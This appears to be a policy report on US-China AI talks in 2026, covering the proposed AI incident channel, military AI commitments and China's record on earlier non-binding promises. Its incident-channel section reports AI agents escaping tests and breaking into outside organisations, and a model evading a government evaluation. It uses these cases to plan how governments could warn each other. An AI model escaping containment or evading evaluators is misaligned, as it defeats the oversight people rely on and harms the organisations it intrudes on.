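Bessent's eight weeks ended in early July without a session. That month, however, American officials raised distillation in Chengdu, and the lead trade negotiators, Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng, held a video call in which the vice premier objected to recent US trade curbs. On 7 September, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning would say only that the two sides were in communication on AI (Shao and Feng, 2026, *外交部：中美双方就AI问题保持着沟通*).

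The session finally took place in the United States on the weekend of 19 and 20 September, about eighteen weeks after the Beijing summit, as part of the eighth round of trade talks. China's commerce ministry called it the "first dialogue" on AI under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). That description is consistent with the Geneva meeting having happened, but it places the new talks in a different channel. The ministry gave AI one sentence, after a longer passage on tariffs, a trade council and an investment council. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Bessent had used the weekend to work on an incident channel.

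### The Washington summit and a new word

Xi's state visit to Washington later that week led to the most specific agreement so far. China's foreign ministry announced that the leaders would "establish a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" and set up a China-US AI Dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* reports that the White House described the results in similar terms. This is the clearest case of both governments publicly making the same promises on AI.

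CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, but that analysts valued the new working groups because they could keep disputes from escalating. *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* (2026), from the German Marshall Fund, an American research organisation, had advised readers to expect little, pointing out that the two countries came with different priorities, politics and business models. It also suggested that talks could prepare for more serious coordination later.

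The two accounts differed on what to call the technology. The White House wrote "super intelligence", or "SI", throughout, and announced that the leaders had agreed to use this term instead of "artificial intelligence". China's foreign ministry wrote "AI". Chinese officials have not publicly disputed the new term, but their readout of the Shenzhen summit two months later still used "AI". American officials have used both terms. After the Shenzhen summit, Bessent said "SI" in a television interview, but Trump told Fox News that the United States was "leading in AI by a lot", according to Frudd's *Bessent* (2026).

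The White House clearly uses "superintelligence" to mean AI in general, so for now the word choice is mostly presentation. It could matter if anyone drafts a detailed text, because people who work on AI normally use the term for a system far more capable than humans in nearly every field. Under that meaning, a channel for "SI incidents" might exclude every incident so far, including this year's escaped agents. The two governments would need to agree on a definition before either could be sure which events it had promised to report.

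On 28 September, a reporter asked China's foreign ministry whether China had moved towards the American position, since the new mechanism covered only safety and warnings while China had long argued for wider, multilateral governance. Spokesperson Guo Jiakun replied that the United Nations should remain the main channel, and that China was also willing to communicate with the United States through the dialogue (Sputnik's *中国外交部谈中美人工智能对话机制* (2026)). Beijing thus presents the bilateral talks as an addition to its UN diplomacy.

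Trump made clear that month that the United States would not slow AI development. ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Xi, by contrast, opened the summit with a call to keep AI "always under human control", according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). Neither position conflicts with a warning channel, which doesn't slow development in either country. That may be why the two leaders could agree on the channel.

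### Bessent's plans and the Shenzhen meeting

Bessent gave the fullest account of the American plan in New York on 10 November. He expected the two sides to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release" and to discuss how to keep human judgment in command. The dialogue was also meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He said Washington and Beijing were still setting up the direct channel, according to Sputnik's *美财政部长：美国和中国启动新一轮人工智能对话* (2026).

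An exchange on testing would go further than anything the two governments had announced in September. It could involve American officials who test models and Chinese institutes that do similar work, and it would give Chinese laboratories some of the help that Sheehan thought was in America's own interest. But ifeng's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026), which covers the speeches Bessent and Xie Feng gave at the same dinner, attributes the plans for a channel and for testing only to Bessent. Xie called for cooperation on trade, technology and culture. Two days after the dinner, China Daily supported the dialogue in an editorial but accused Washington of contradicting itself by promoting cooperation on AI while restricting high-tech exports.

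Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. In the Chinese readout, carried by Global Times (2026), Xi called on both countries to strengthen communication and coordination, guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control. China did not mention testing or announce progress on the channel.

American officials described further agreements. Bessent told CNBC the next day that the presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions, but neither government included this in a written statement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Trump announced "joint guardrails" and told Fox News that both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", as long as they did not destroy "trillions of dollars of value", according to Frudd. He had just spoken in Shenzhen against regulating AI. He did not say what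 the joint guardrails were, so nobody can check whether either side has adopted them.

Even the channel sounded less certain after the Shenzhen summit. In September the two governments had agreed to "establish" one, but the Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* describes an agreement "in principle to explore" a way of notifying each other, with its scope and operation still unclear. The weaker wording is the newspaper's and may not reflect any retreat by either government, but it is consistent with the lack of any announced progress in the eight weeks between the two summits.

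### Did the November session take place?

The only published date for the next session is 27 November. *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, in the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News, reports that both sides had formally confirmed it and were preparing through the trade mechanism. Abiri (2026), *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, an opinion piece published in the Chinese business magazine Caixin three days before that date, has a caption that still gave only November for the dialogue. No readout or news report shows that officials met on the 27th, and neither government has announced a postponement.

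Other US-China groups that met in November did publish accounts:

| Group | Met | First Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Military crisis communication | 2–3 November | 13 November |
| Board of Trade | 13 November | 19 November |
| Military maritime safety | 18–20 November | 20 November |
| Agricultural trade | 23–24 November | 25 November |
| AI dialogue | Planned for 27 November | None by 5 December |

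The dates for the military groups come from Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026), and those for farm trade come from Ámbito's *China y EEUU avanzan en negociaciones por el comercio agrícola*. China took ten days to publish anything after the military crisis meeting, so eight days without an announcement about the AI session do not show that it didn't take place. But the two governments usually announce meetings of this kind, and both had reason to publicize this one. The session seems somewhat more likely to have been delayed than held in secret.

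The silence may also reflect who runs the dialogue. Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？* reports that when a Bloomberg reporter asked on 8 October when the dialogue would first meet and whether senior officials would attend, Mao Ning referred the question to the "competent department". The foreign ministry had announced the dialogue but evidently did not run it. The arrangement is also unclear, since the reporter asked about a first meeting after the September session had already taken place.

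The presidents have another chance to discuss AI at the G20 summit near Miami on 14 and 15 December. Trump told Fox News that Xi would attend, according to Vesti's *Трамп: председатель КНР Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в США*. Dnews' *Ο Τραμπ δεν αναμένει τον Πούτιν στη Σύνοδο των G20 στη Φλόριντα* forecasts a separate meeting between them, their fourth since May. Neither government has published plans for AI at the summit, and AI may have to compete with trade for the presidents' time, since the current trade truce expires on 10 January 2027. *G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'* (Patrick, 2026) reported in July that Washington had hollowed out the G20's own agenda, so a result on AI is more likely to come from the two presidents than from the group.

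### What an incident channel has to specify

OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Anthropic later found that its models had compromised three other organisations that month, the German Marshall Fund notes. OpenAI has also acknowledged that its agents entered an Australian government data portal. None of these incidents is known to have caused a crisis between the United States and China, but a similar incident could.

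Suppose an American company's AI agents escape from a test and enter the network of a Chinese electricity company. Chinese defenders would see an intrusion from American servers, but could not tell from it whether a government had ordered it. Christopher LaRoche pointed out in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that it is unclear how either government "would assure the other a deliberate attack was not underway". Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University had warned of the same danger in May. A channel between the two governments could help, but only if they had settled four matters beforehand.

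| Matter to settle | What they have announced | What the escaped agents would require |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as an incident | No definition | Unauthorised entry by an AI agent into systems in the other country, including suspected cases |
| Who answers | Nobody named | A duty officer available at all hours, with access to the company and to cyber-defence agencies |
| How fast | Prompt warnings, no time limit | A short first message within hours of discovery, details later |
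| What each side discloses | Nothing specified | Which systems the agents reached, whether they are still running and how to block them |

The gaps in the middle column have been plain since September, when Berkowitz observed that nobody had explained which incidents would be serious enough to warrant an alert. On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) still found no public statement of who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. The governments may have settled some of this privately. Operators need to know the rules, but some details, such as telephone numbers, don't need to be public.

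Defining an incident is hard. The investor Stephen Wu asked whether it would mean "a stolen model? an AI-enabled intrusion? a market crash?" If a stolen model counted, Washington could use the emergency channel to complain about distillation, and the channel would become another place to argue about trade. A narrow definition would avoid that but might miss an unfamiliar kind of accident. One solution would be to list a few events that each side must report and let either side ask about anything else.

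Being able to ask matters because the government responsible may not know about an incident. Anthropic discovered its three cases only afterwards. The United States has no general federal rule requiring developers to report such an escape, whereas Chinese companies must report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities. In the invented case, Chinese officials might therefore learn of the attack before American ones. A channel only for warnings would go unused until the American company told its government, but if Beijing could send an urgent question, Washington could at least start investigating.

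It may also be unclear which government to call. Kimi K3, the model from the Chinese company Moonshot, got around a British government test in August. If it had entered an American network from there, Washington could have called London, which was running the model, or Beijing, whose company had made it. Open-weight models will make this problem common, because the developer may not know who is running a copy. The country where the agents are running would have to be mainly responsible for giving a warning, while the developer's country might agree to help explain how to stop them.

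The officials who answer the telephone must also be able to act. Bessent and He Lifeng lead the talks, but Treasury staff don't normally defend computer networks, and a vice premier's trade office is unlikely to know which AI agents have escaped in Shanghai. The June executive order gave the National Security Agency a central role in assessing models' hacking abilities, so it is better placed to answer technical questions. But Beijing might find it hard to trust an American intelligence agency's assurance that an intrusion was accidental. A civilian contact who could reach the agency quickly might work better.

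The last difficulty is what to disclose. To stop the agents, Chinese defenders would need to know which servers the agents were using and which weakness they had exploited, but the same information could help China attack other networks with that weakness. A first message could leave the weakness out and give only server addresses, times and the steps already taken to shut the agents down. Chinese defenders could compare these details with their own records. This would also make the message more credible, since a government that had ordered the attack could also call it an accident. Matching records would not prove the attack was accidental, but it would be some reassurance if the agents stopped when Washington promised they would.

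None of this requires either country to give up chips, models or its place in the AI race. Both would benefit from a working channel even while they distrusted each other, so the promise would need little enforcement. The main drawback is embarrassment, because each government would have to admit its companies' failures to its rival.

### A process that can grow, or a label on trade diplomacy?

On the hopeful reading, the talks have become more specific each time. The presidents agreed on an undefined dialogue in May, officials met in September, and both governments then accepted a named task that outsiders can follow up. China has also behaved differently since the 2024 meeting in Geneva, where, by American accounts, its complaints about chip restrictions dominated the AI talks. Its readout from Shenzhen did not mention chips, although Washington had tightened the rules on renting them three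 days before. China's foreign and commerce ministries protested separately.

Hopeful observers don't expect much more than this for now. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks Trump can approve talks more easily because he is confident in the American lead, but Chan considers an AI arms control treaty "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". MacCarthy and Schonander argue that the talks should stay modest anyway. They want the two sides to exchange technical practices, without negotiating, on shared problems such as cyber threats, weapons misuse and unreliable systems. They would exclude export controls, open-source policy and access to American models. That would avoid a repeat of Geneva, but only if Beijing were willing to attend without being able to raise its main complaint.

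Sceptics can point out that trade officials run the talks, that the only session in 2026 was part of a trade round, and that China's account of it gave AI one sentence. The presidents also needed results to announce from three summits, and an AI dialogue is easy to announce. If safety were the main purpose, one would expect the two governments to name the agencies that test models and respond to cyberattacks. The Asia Society warns in *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* that without agencies able to evaluate models, set thresholds and follow through, the leaders' support produces "a channel rather than a process".

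The link to trade also has advantages, because Bessent and He meet often and have direct access to their presidents, which the Geneva delegations may have lacked. But it exposes the AI talks to trade disputes. United Daily News' *美政府示警大陸投資風險* (2026) reports that on 1 December China's commerce ministry complained that the US Treasury had sanctioned Chinese AI start-ups over alleged theft of trade secrets. Bessent runs the Treasury, so he is both asking China to share information about AI accidents and punishing Chinese AI companies.

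Delays also affect talks outside AI, and China is not the only cause. A memorandum on preventing military accidents, which Beijing made public after the Washington summit, was also unfinished in November, partly because American officials disagreed among themselves, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). The two militaries nevertheless kept meeting. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told The Straits Times that frequent summits become valuable when they build enough capacity "to reduce the need for presidential intervention in every dispute". The AI talks do not yet meet that standard, because the main steps this year have come at or near the time of presidential meetings.

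The sceptical reading fits what the two governments have delivered so far, while the hopeful one relies mostly on their plans. They could easily change that if each named an office to answer messages on the channel, sent a test message and announced that the other side had replied. Neither would have to reveal anything about its models.

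## Has China accepted limits on military AI?

China has accepted one limit on military AI in writing. In November 2024 Presidents Xi and Biden agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Since then China has declined to join other governments' texts on military AI, and in February 2026 the United States also declined to join one. In November 2026 an American official announced a wider understanding that people must take part in military decisions made with AI, but neither government has put it in writing.

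Restraint is riskier in military AI than anywhere else. Testing a chatbot more carefully may delay a company by a few weeks, but an army whose weapons wait for human approval may lose a battle to one whose weapons don't. It also can't easily find out beforehand whether its enemy is keeping the same promise. By Downs, Rocke and Barsoom's reasoning, promises like this need strong enforcement, but the existing ones have no enforcement at all.

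### One sentence from Lima

When Biden and Xi met in Lima, Peru, on 16 November 2024, they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). China's foreign ministry published almost the same sentence, and Pekingnology's *Chinese, U.S. readouts of Xi-Biden meeting in Lima* prints both accounts. The American readout also includes a promise to develop military AI "in a prudent and responsible manner". The Chinese readout does not include this promise, so only the nuclear sentence counts as a public commitment by both governments.

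The Lima sentence covers one step in a long process. Before a president decides, satellites and radars have to detect an attack, analysts have to judge whether it is real, and officers have to prepare possible responses. *Advancing Governance at the Nexus of Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (Su, Chernavskikh and Wan, 2025) lists early warning, intelligence, command systems and missile guidance among the areas where armed forces could use AI, but the Lima sentence mentions none of them.

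Suppose one AI system reports incoming missiles, and a second ranks the possible responses and recommends a launch. The president has ten minutes to decide and approves the launch. Because a human made the decision, the government has kept its commitment, even if the warning was false.

Britain, France and the United States had gone further in 2022, promising to keep humans in control of "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions concerning nuclear weapons employment". China has not accepted the word "informing", which covers warning and intelligence, or "executing", which covers whatever happens after the order.

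Even the broader wording leaves out conventional weapons. Su and colleagues explain that AI could help conventional long-range missiles find and hit mobile nuclear launchers. A government that expected to lose its launchers this way would have a reason to use them early in a crisis, even if no AI system was involved in its own nuclear decisions.

### Was the nuclear statement free?

Sceptics say the two presidents gave up nothing. The Biden administration had already prohibited letting AI make the decision to use nuclear weapons in a national security memo a month before Lima, according to GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes*. China's leaders insist on the Communist Party's command of the armed forces, so they are unlikely to have wanted a machine to make that decision. Outsiders also cannot check the software in either government's command systems.

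The statement also did not address the weapons themselves. Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*, which draws on Reuters, reported at the time that official nuclear talks had stalled. It cited a Pentagon estimate that China had 500 operational warheads and would probably have more than 1,000 by 2030, many of them at higher readiness. Forces at higher readiness can fire sooner after a warning, so the quality of the warning matters more. The presidents' statement did not cover early warning.

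In the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024), Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, defended the statement as the first of its kind between the two countries. It took months to secure. China probably held out because it has long resisted nuclear arms talks with the United States, whose arsenal is far larger, and even a harmless sentence about nuclear weapons sets a precedent for such talks. On that reading, China made a small diplomatic concession but no military one.

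It is unclear whether the AI talks in Geneva that May contributed as much to the statement as is sometimes claimed. Asia Financial reports that the officials there were not believed to have discussed nuclear decisions.

Some Chinese experts see the sentence as something to build on. AI Safety in China summarises a proposal by Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University, who wants other nuclear powers, including Russia, Britain and France, to join, and Beijing and Washington to add detailed frameworks for assessing and controlling the risks. Sun considers a total ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic and wants the two countries to agree on red lines instead. One such line might be that an officer must confirm any AI warning with a separate sensor before it reaches a president.

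Nobody has built much on it yet. In 2025 the UN General Assembly passed a resolution on the risks of combining AI with nuclear weapons, but every nuclear-armed state voted against it or abstained, according to *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), a commentary from RSIS, a Singapore research school. Trump, Xi and Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, lead three of the governments Sun had in mind. When they met in Shenzhen in November 2026, they agreed only to keep discussing how to reduce nuclear risks, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

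### The summits on military AI

Governments have held three summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which the Netherlands and South Korea started. The summits' texts are not legally binding.

China signed the first declaration on military AI, the "Call to Action" issued in The Hague in February 2023, though it recommended working through the United Nations. Just Security's *Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by the REAIM Summit* counts 57 signatories, including every permanent member of the UN Security Council except Russia. Reuters' *US, China, other nations urge ‘responsible’ use of military artificial intelligence* reports more than 60 and calls the text modest. Critics complained that it did not deal with AI-guided drones.

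China attended the Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) summit in Seoul in September 2024 but did not endorse its "Blueprint for Action". The South Korean Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Outcome of Responsible AI in Military Domain (REAIM) Summit 2024* (2024) gives 61 supporting states, and Palayer and Bruun (2025) later counted 63 in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*. The United States endorsed the text, India and Israel did not, and the organisers had not invited Russia. China was one of about 30 countries present that did not endorse it, according to the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *U.S.-China Competition Looms Large at Seoul Summit on Use of AI*.

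Fortune's headline about China refusing to ban AI from controlling nuclear weapons was misleading. The Blueprint has 20 points, and the nuclear one repeats the broad wording of 2022 and is not an enforceable ban. China may have objected to that point, another point or the forum. Two months later it accepted the narrower sentence in Lima, so it evidently did not object to human control of the launch decision itself.

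The third summit, held in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, drew less support. Only 35 of the 85 countries attending signed its declaration at first, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*. The Spanish Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* now lists 45 signatories, including three nuclear powers, Britain, France and Pakistan. Neither China nor the United States has signed. The signatories affirmed human responsibility for AI-powered weapons and encouraged clear chains of command. They would share information about national oversight only "where consistent with national security", which lets each government decide what it shares.

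| Text | States behind it | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague Call to Action (February 2023) | 57 or more | Signed | Signed |
| US-led Political Declaration (November 2023) | 58 by November 2024 | Did not sign | Wrote and signed it |
| Seoul Blueprint (September 2024) | 61, later 63 | Attended, did not sign | Signed |
| Lima nuclear statement (November 2024) | 2 | Agreed | Agreed |
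| UN resolution on AI and nuclear weapons (2025) | Majority of votes cast | Opposed or abstained | Opposed or abstained |
| A Coruña Pathways to Action (February 2026) | 45 | Did not sign | Did not sign |

The United States wrote the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (U.S. State Department, 2023), and 45 other states joined it at the launch that November. Joint Base San Antonio, a U.S. military base, describes several of its ten measures: militaries should test AI systems throughout their working lives, design them to detect and avoid unintended behaviour, and have senior officials review the uses with the most serious consequences. The Lieber Institute's *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* notes that endorsing governments also commit to ensuring that their armed forces put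 the principles into practice.

The Political Declaration is more specific than the call from The Hague, but the United States weakened it before the launch. The February 2023 draft included the broad nuclear wording, which American officials removed after consulting allies, explaining that the subject needed "much more discussion". The final version has no nuclear clause, so China cannot have rejected it because of one.

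China was "notably absent" when other states joined a declaration written in Washington, Amber Wang reported in the South China Morning Post. One possible reason is China's stated preference for working through the UN, but that doesn't explain why it did not support a UN text on AI and nuclear weapons in a 2025 vote.

The same vote makes it hard to single China out. At the UN, China and the United States took much the same position on nuclear weapons, and in A Coruña the United States declined to endorse principles close to those it had once asked others to endorse. RSIS suggests that governments with nuclear weapons don't want conditions on how they use them. In 2023 and 2024, however, the United States signed the more detailed texts and China did not.

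### Which autonomous weapons would China ban?

An autonomous weapon is usually defined as one that, once switched on, "can select and engage a target without further intervention by a human operator". Palayer and Bruun report that most states at the UN talks supported that wording in 2024. The talks, held under a treaty on conventional weapons, have gone on in some form since 2013. They work by consensus, so a single government can block a result, and the participants have not agreed even on a definition. Many favour prohibiting some autonomous weapons and restricting the rest.

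China sounds more willing than most major powers to accept a ban on autonomous weapons, but it has described the weapons it would ban so narrowly that few armies would want one. In 2018 it supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, though not on developing them. Its paper for that year's talks listed five basic characteristics of such weapons, and it again described them narrowly in 2022.

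| China's characteristic | What it means | A weapon that would escape |
|---|---|---|
| Lethality | It carries enough force to kill | A system that only jams or disables equipment |
| Autonomy | No human intervenes at any point in the task | A drone whose operator approves each attack |
| No termination | Nobody can stop it once it has started | A drone with an abort command |
| Indiscriminate effect | It kills whatever the conditions or targets | A missile that attacks only tanks |
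| Evolution | It learns and expands its abilities beyond what humans expect | A drone with fixed software |

If the ban covers only weapons with all five characteristics, as the list implies, an engineer could exempt almost any design by adding an off switch. A swarm of drones that finds and kills soldiers without human approval would remain legal as long as its commander could recall it. The fourth characteristic adds little, because the laws of war already prohibit weapons that cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians. At the 2024 talks, nobody disputed that autonomous weapons that can't comply with those laws are illegal.

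The American position isn't much more demanding. In 2023 the United States and five allies proposed draft articles that based their prohibitions on existing humanitarian law. The following year Pakistan, Austria and others argued that a weapon should be banned if nobody can explain its behaviour or trace it to a responsible person, and the United States disagreed. The United States is open about wanting few new rules. China's position involves about the same restraint but earns better publicity, because China supports a ban in principle while defining it so narrowly that it would prohibit very little.

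China's more general 2021 position paper on military AI has a similar weakness. In it, China wrote that countries should never use military AI "as a tool to start a war or pursue hegemony", and opposed using an advantage in AI to undermine other countries' sovereignty. These are limits on a government's purposes, and governments nearly always describe their own purposes as defensive. Beijing regards Taiwan as Chinese territory, so it would not consider an AI-assisted attack on the island a violation of another country's sovereignty. The paper does make one practical proposal, that each state set up a mechanism to hold people accountable for what military AI does.

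### The understanding from Shenzhen

The evidence for the newest commitment is a statement by the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. In a television interview on 20 November 2026, the day after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, Bessent said the two had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" ("SI" is the administration's term for AI). The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that he counted this among the main achievements of Trump's trip.

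Later in the interview Bessent described the agreement differently, saying both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". This version covers only the launch of large operations, while the first covered every military decision made by AI. It would allow a general to order an attack in which a thousand drones choose their own targets, which the first version would prohibit.

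"Involved" is also a weak word, because an officer who has four seconds to approve each target on a screen is involved even if they do little more than press a button.

China has not endorsed either version. The Chinese readout, also carried in Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), places Xi's call for human control in a sentence about AI's safety risks and does not mention military decisions. Bessent may well have reported the conversation correctly, since his remark is consistent with Xi's public statements. But neither country's defence ministry has published anything that an officer could follow, and if China later ignored the understanding, it could deny that it existed.

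Armed forces want AI largely because it is faster than people, and a human in the process slows it down. This makes it hard to accept Bessent's further argument that the promise had "nothing to do with competition".

### What the two armed forces are doing

The limited public evidence suggests that the Chinese military wants AI to speed up its decisions. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that the People's Liberation Army has sought to use AI to make decisions faster than its adversaries can. China's 2019 defence white paper had already described "intelligent warfare" as on the horizon. Papers and patents that Reuters reviewed this year show researchers at military institutions training defence systems on the outputs of American models. Such research is much better evidence of what the military wants than of what its units have in the field or how much freedom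 commanders give those systems.

The United States is more open about its plans. On 30 September 2026, days after Xi's visit to Washington, the secretary of war, Pete Hegseth, announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the military's use of AI and drones, according to Frudd. Pentagon policy from 2023 required "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but did not say what level is appropriate. In June Senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills meant to preserve human judgment and accountability and to protect the skills of soldiers who work with AI, but Congress has passed neither.

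Neither government is breaking its promises by doing this, because the promises allow nearly all of it. A new drone command and a Chinese system that picks targets in seconds are both compatible with human control of nuclear launches and with a human ordering each major operation. There is also no public sign that either military dropped a programme or changed an order because of Lima or Shenzhen.

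Liao agrees with the principle Bessent described but worries about how it will work in war. He argues that unless governments define which decisions people must make, commanders under pressure could come to rely on whatever the machine recommends. He also points out that there are still few concrete scenarios of how an AI error might start or worsen a war. Without them, both militaries will find it hard to know which decisions they most need to protect.

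## Did China keep earlier non-binding promises to the United States?

China has kept some of its non-binding promises to the United States but not others. It largely stopped exporting complete ballistic missiles and gave up nuclear cooperation with Iran, but Chinese companies went on supplying missile parts. Chinese hackers broke into fewer American companies around the time of a 2015 promise, but by late 2018 the US government was accusing China of breaking it. Chinese officials have also left calls on crisis telephone lines unanswered when relations were tense.

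No court could enforce these promises, just as none could enforce an AI declaration. But Washington often backed them with sanctions or offered something in return, so they show how China treats a promise when it has other reasons to keep it. China would probably comply less with an AI declaration that came with neither.

### The 2015 understanding on commercial hacking

The United States put pressure on China over cyber theft for sixteen months before the two sides reached an agreement. In May 2014 it charged five Chinese military officers with stealing trade secrets from companies including Westinghouse and US Steel. In April 2015 President Obama signed an order allowing sanctions on people and companies that profit from cyber theft, and that summer the press reported that he was ready to use it against Chinese state-owned companies and senior officials. Segal and Laskai write in *A New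 Old Threat* that such sanctions would have overshadowed Xi's first summit in Washington. China sent Meng Jianzhu, one of the Party's highest-ranking officials, to negotiate.

On 25 September 2015 Obama announced a "common understanding" that neither the US nor the Chinese government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property" for commercial advantage. He was cautious about the promise, asking "Are words followed by action?", as the Los Angeles Times (2015) reported. According to the transcript published by the Obama administration (2015), he also said that the US government did not engage in such espionage, so by the US account only China might have to change its conduct. The Carnegie Endowment notes that no Chinese leader had previously accepted the American distinction between hacking for profit and hacking for national security. The G20 countries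 adopted a similar text later that year.

The wording still allowed spying for national security, so a theft from a defence contractor, or from a maker of technology with both civilian and military uses, might not count as a violation. The word "knowingly" also let a government deny responsibility for hackers it did not formally employ.

The best-known attempt to measure the result is *Redline Drawn* (2016), by the American security company FireEye. FireEye tracked 72 groups that it suspected of working from China or for Chinese interests, and found 262 successful break-ins between early 2013 and mid-2016, 182 of them at American organisations. The number of break-ins active in a month fell from more than 70 in April 2014 to fewer than five in May 2016, according to FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016). Fortune's *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in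 U.S* (2016) reported that security executives and government advisers thought China appeared to be keeping its word.

FireEye's figures cover only what the company could see, mostly through its customers, and a more skilful intruder might have escaped notice. Since 262 break-ins over 40 months is fewer than seven new ones a month, the monthly totals probably count each break-in for as long as it lasted, so part of the fall could reflect victims expelling hackers faster. But FireEye had no commercial reason to exaggerate the fall. It cut its 2016 revenue forecast from at least $780 million to at most $728 million, partly because attacks had become quicker to clean up, according to International Business Times' *Decline in Chinese hacking causes cybersecurity firm FireEye to slash jobs*.

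The bigger reason to doubt that the promise reduced hacking is that the decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before Obama and Xi met. FireEye saw a further drop just before Xi's visit, but Beijing may have arranged that drop to avoid embarrassment. Hacking also continued after the visit, with 13 groups breaking into companies in the United States, Europe and Japan between September 2015 and June 2016. One group collected files on navigation software from an American technology company. Such software also has military uses, so even this case may not have broken the promise.

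### Did the hackers come back?

American assessments became harsher during 2018, but they did not all agree. In April CNAS (2018), a Washington think tank, found fairly limited evidence of intrusions that blatantly broke the deal's terms, and suggested that the word "knowingly" in the deal had encouraged China to make its hacking more deniable. A US counterintelligence report that year found that Chinese activity had continued, though at lower volumes than before the deal, according to Lawfare's *What the National Counterintelligence and Security Center Really Said*. In September *Hacking for ca$h* (2018), by the Australian think tank ASPI with American and German colleagues, concluded that China was not keeping its commitments.

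The United States made the accusation formal in December 2018, when it charged members of a hacking group called APT10. The Justice Department's *Deputy Attorney General Rod J. Rosenstein Announces Charges Against Chinese Hackers* states that the alleged activity violated the 2015 commitment. Britain also accused China of breaking its promises to the UK and the G20, according to The Jakarta Post's *US indicts Chinese govt hackers over attacks in 12 countries* (2018). By then two governments and several security companies were describing much the same thing, though an indictment is not a conviction.

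None of the three main explanations for the earlier fall fits all the evidence. Some Obama officials credited one of them, American pressure. The 2014 indictments came just before the decline began, but the threat of sanctions came too late to have started it. Lawfare also doubts that indictments could outweigh the enormous commercial value of what China was stealing.

FireEye gave more weight to changes inside China. Xi was centralising control of military hacking and punishing officials who used state resources for private ends, which could have stopped soldiers from stealing secrets for their own profit. But the military's new cyber force was created only in December 2015, after most of the fall in hacking.

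Segal and Laskai suggest that Beijing may have intended to keep stealing and only "to stop getting caught". On this account, it moved the work from noisy military hackers to more skilled ones in the Ministry of State Security, and presented a change it already wanted as a concession. Three cases that the Justice Department announced in late 2018 fit this account because they involved that ministry. Segal and Laskai also say China may have kept the promise while it was useful and dropped it when the Trump administration imposed tariffs and investment limits.

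Pressure and reorganisation together seem the most likely cause of the fall in hacking, and better concealment probably made the fall look larger than it was. The promise probably added little restraint, but it gave Britain and the United States an agreed standard to cite in 2018, which they would not have had if Xi had reduced the hacking quietly.

### Nuclear exports: a promise that became law

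China has kept its promises on nuclear exports better. For *Integrating a Rising Power into Global Nonproliferation Regimes*, Medeiros (2002) interviewed officials on both sides to study two decades of these negotiations. Medeiros found that American diplomacy mattered throughout but worked best where Chinese officials were already changing their minds. Medeiros's later book makes a similar case for American influence, according to the Rising Powers Initiative's *Reluctant Restraint*.

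In late 1995 a subsidiary of China's state nuclear company sold 5,000 ring magnets to a Pakistani laboratory that enriched uranium for weapons. China had joined the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1992, but its internal rules did not cover the magnets. The foreign ministry dismissed the reports as rumours, though officials at the nuclear company admitted the sale. For three months the United States approved no export loans for projects in China, and US law could have forced it to cancel $10 billion in loan guarantees. On 11 May 1996 China promised not to assist nuclear facilities that were not under international inspection.

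Chinese law followed sixteen months later, when the September 1997 regulations introduced export licences, penalties and a control list identical to the one other nuclear suppliers used. China then promised to issue rules on dual-use nuclear goods by July 1998, and did so in June 1998.

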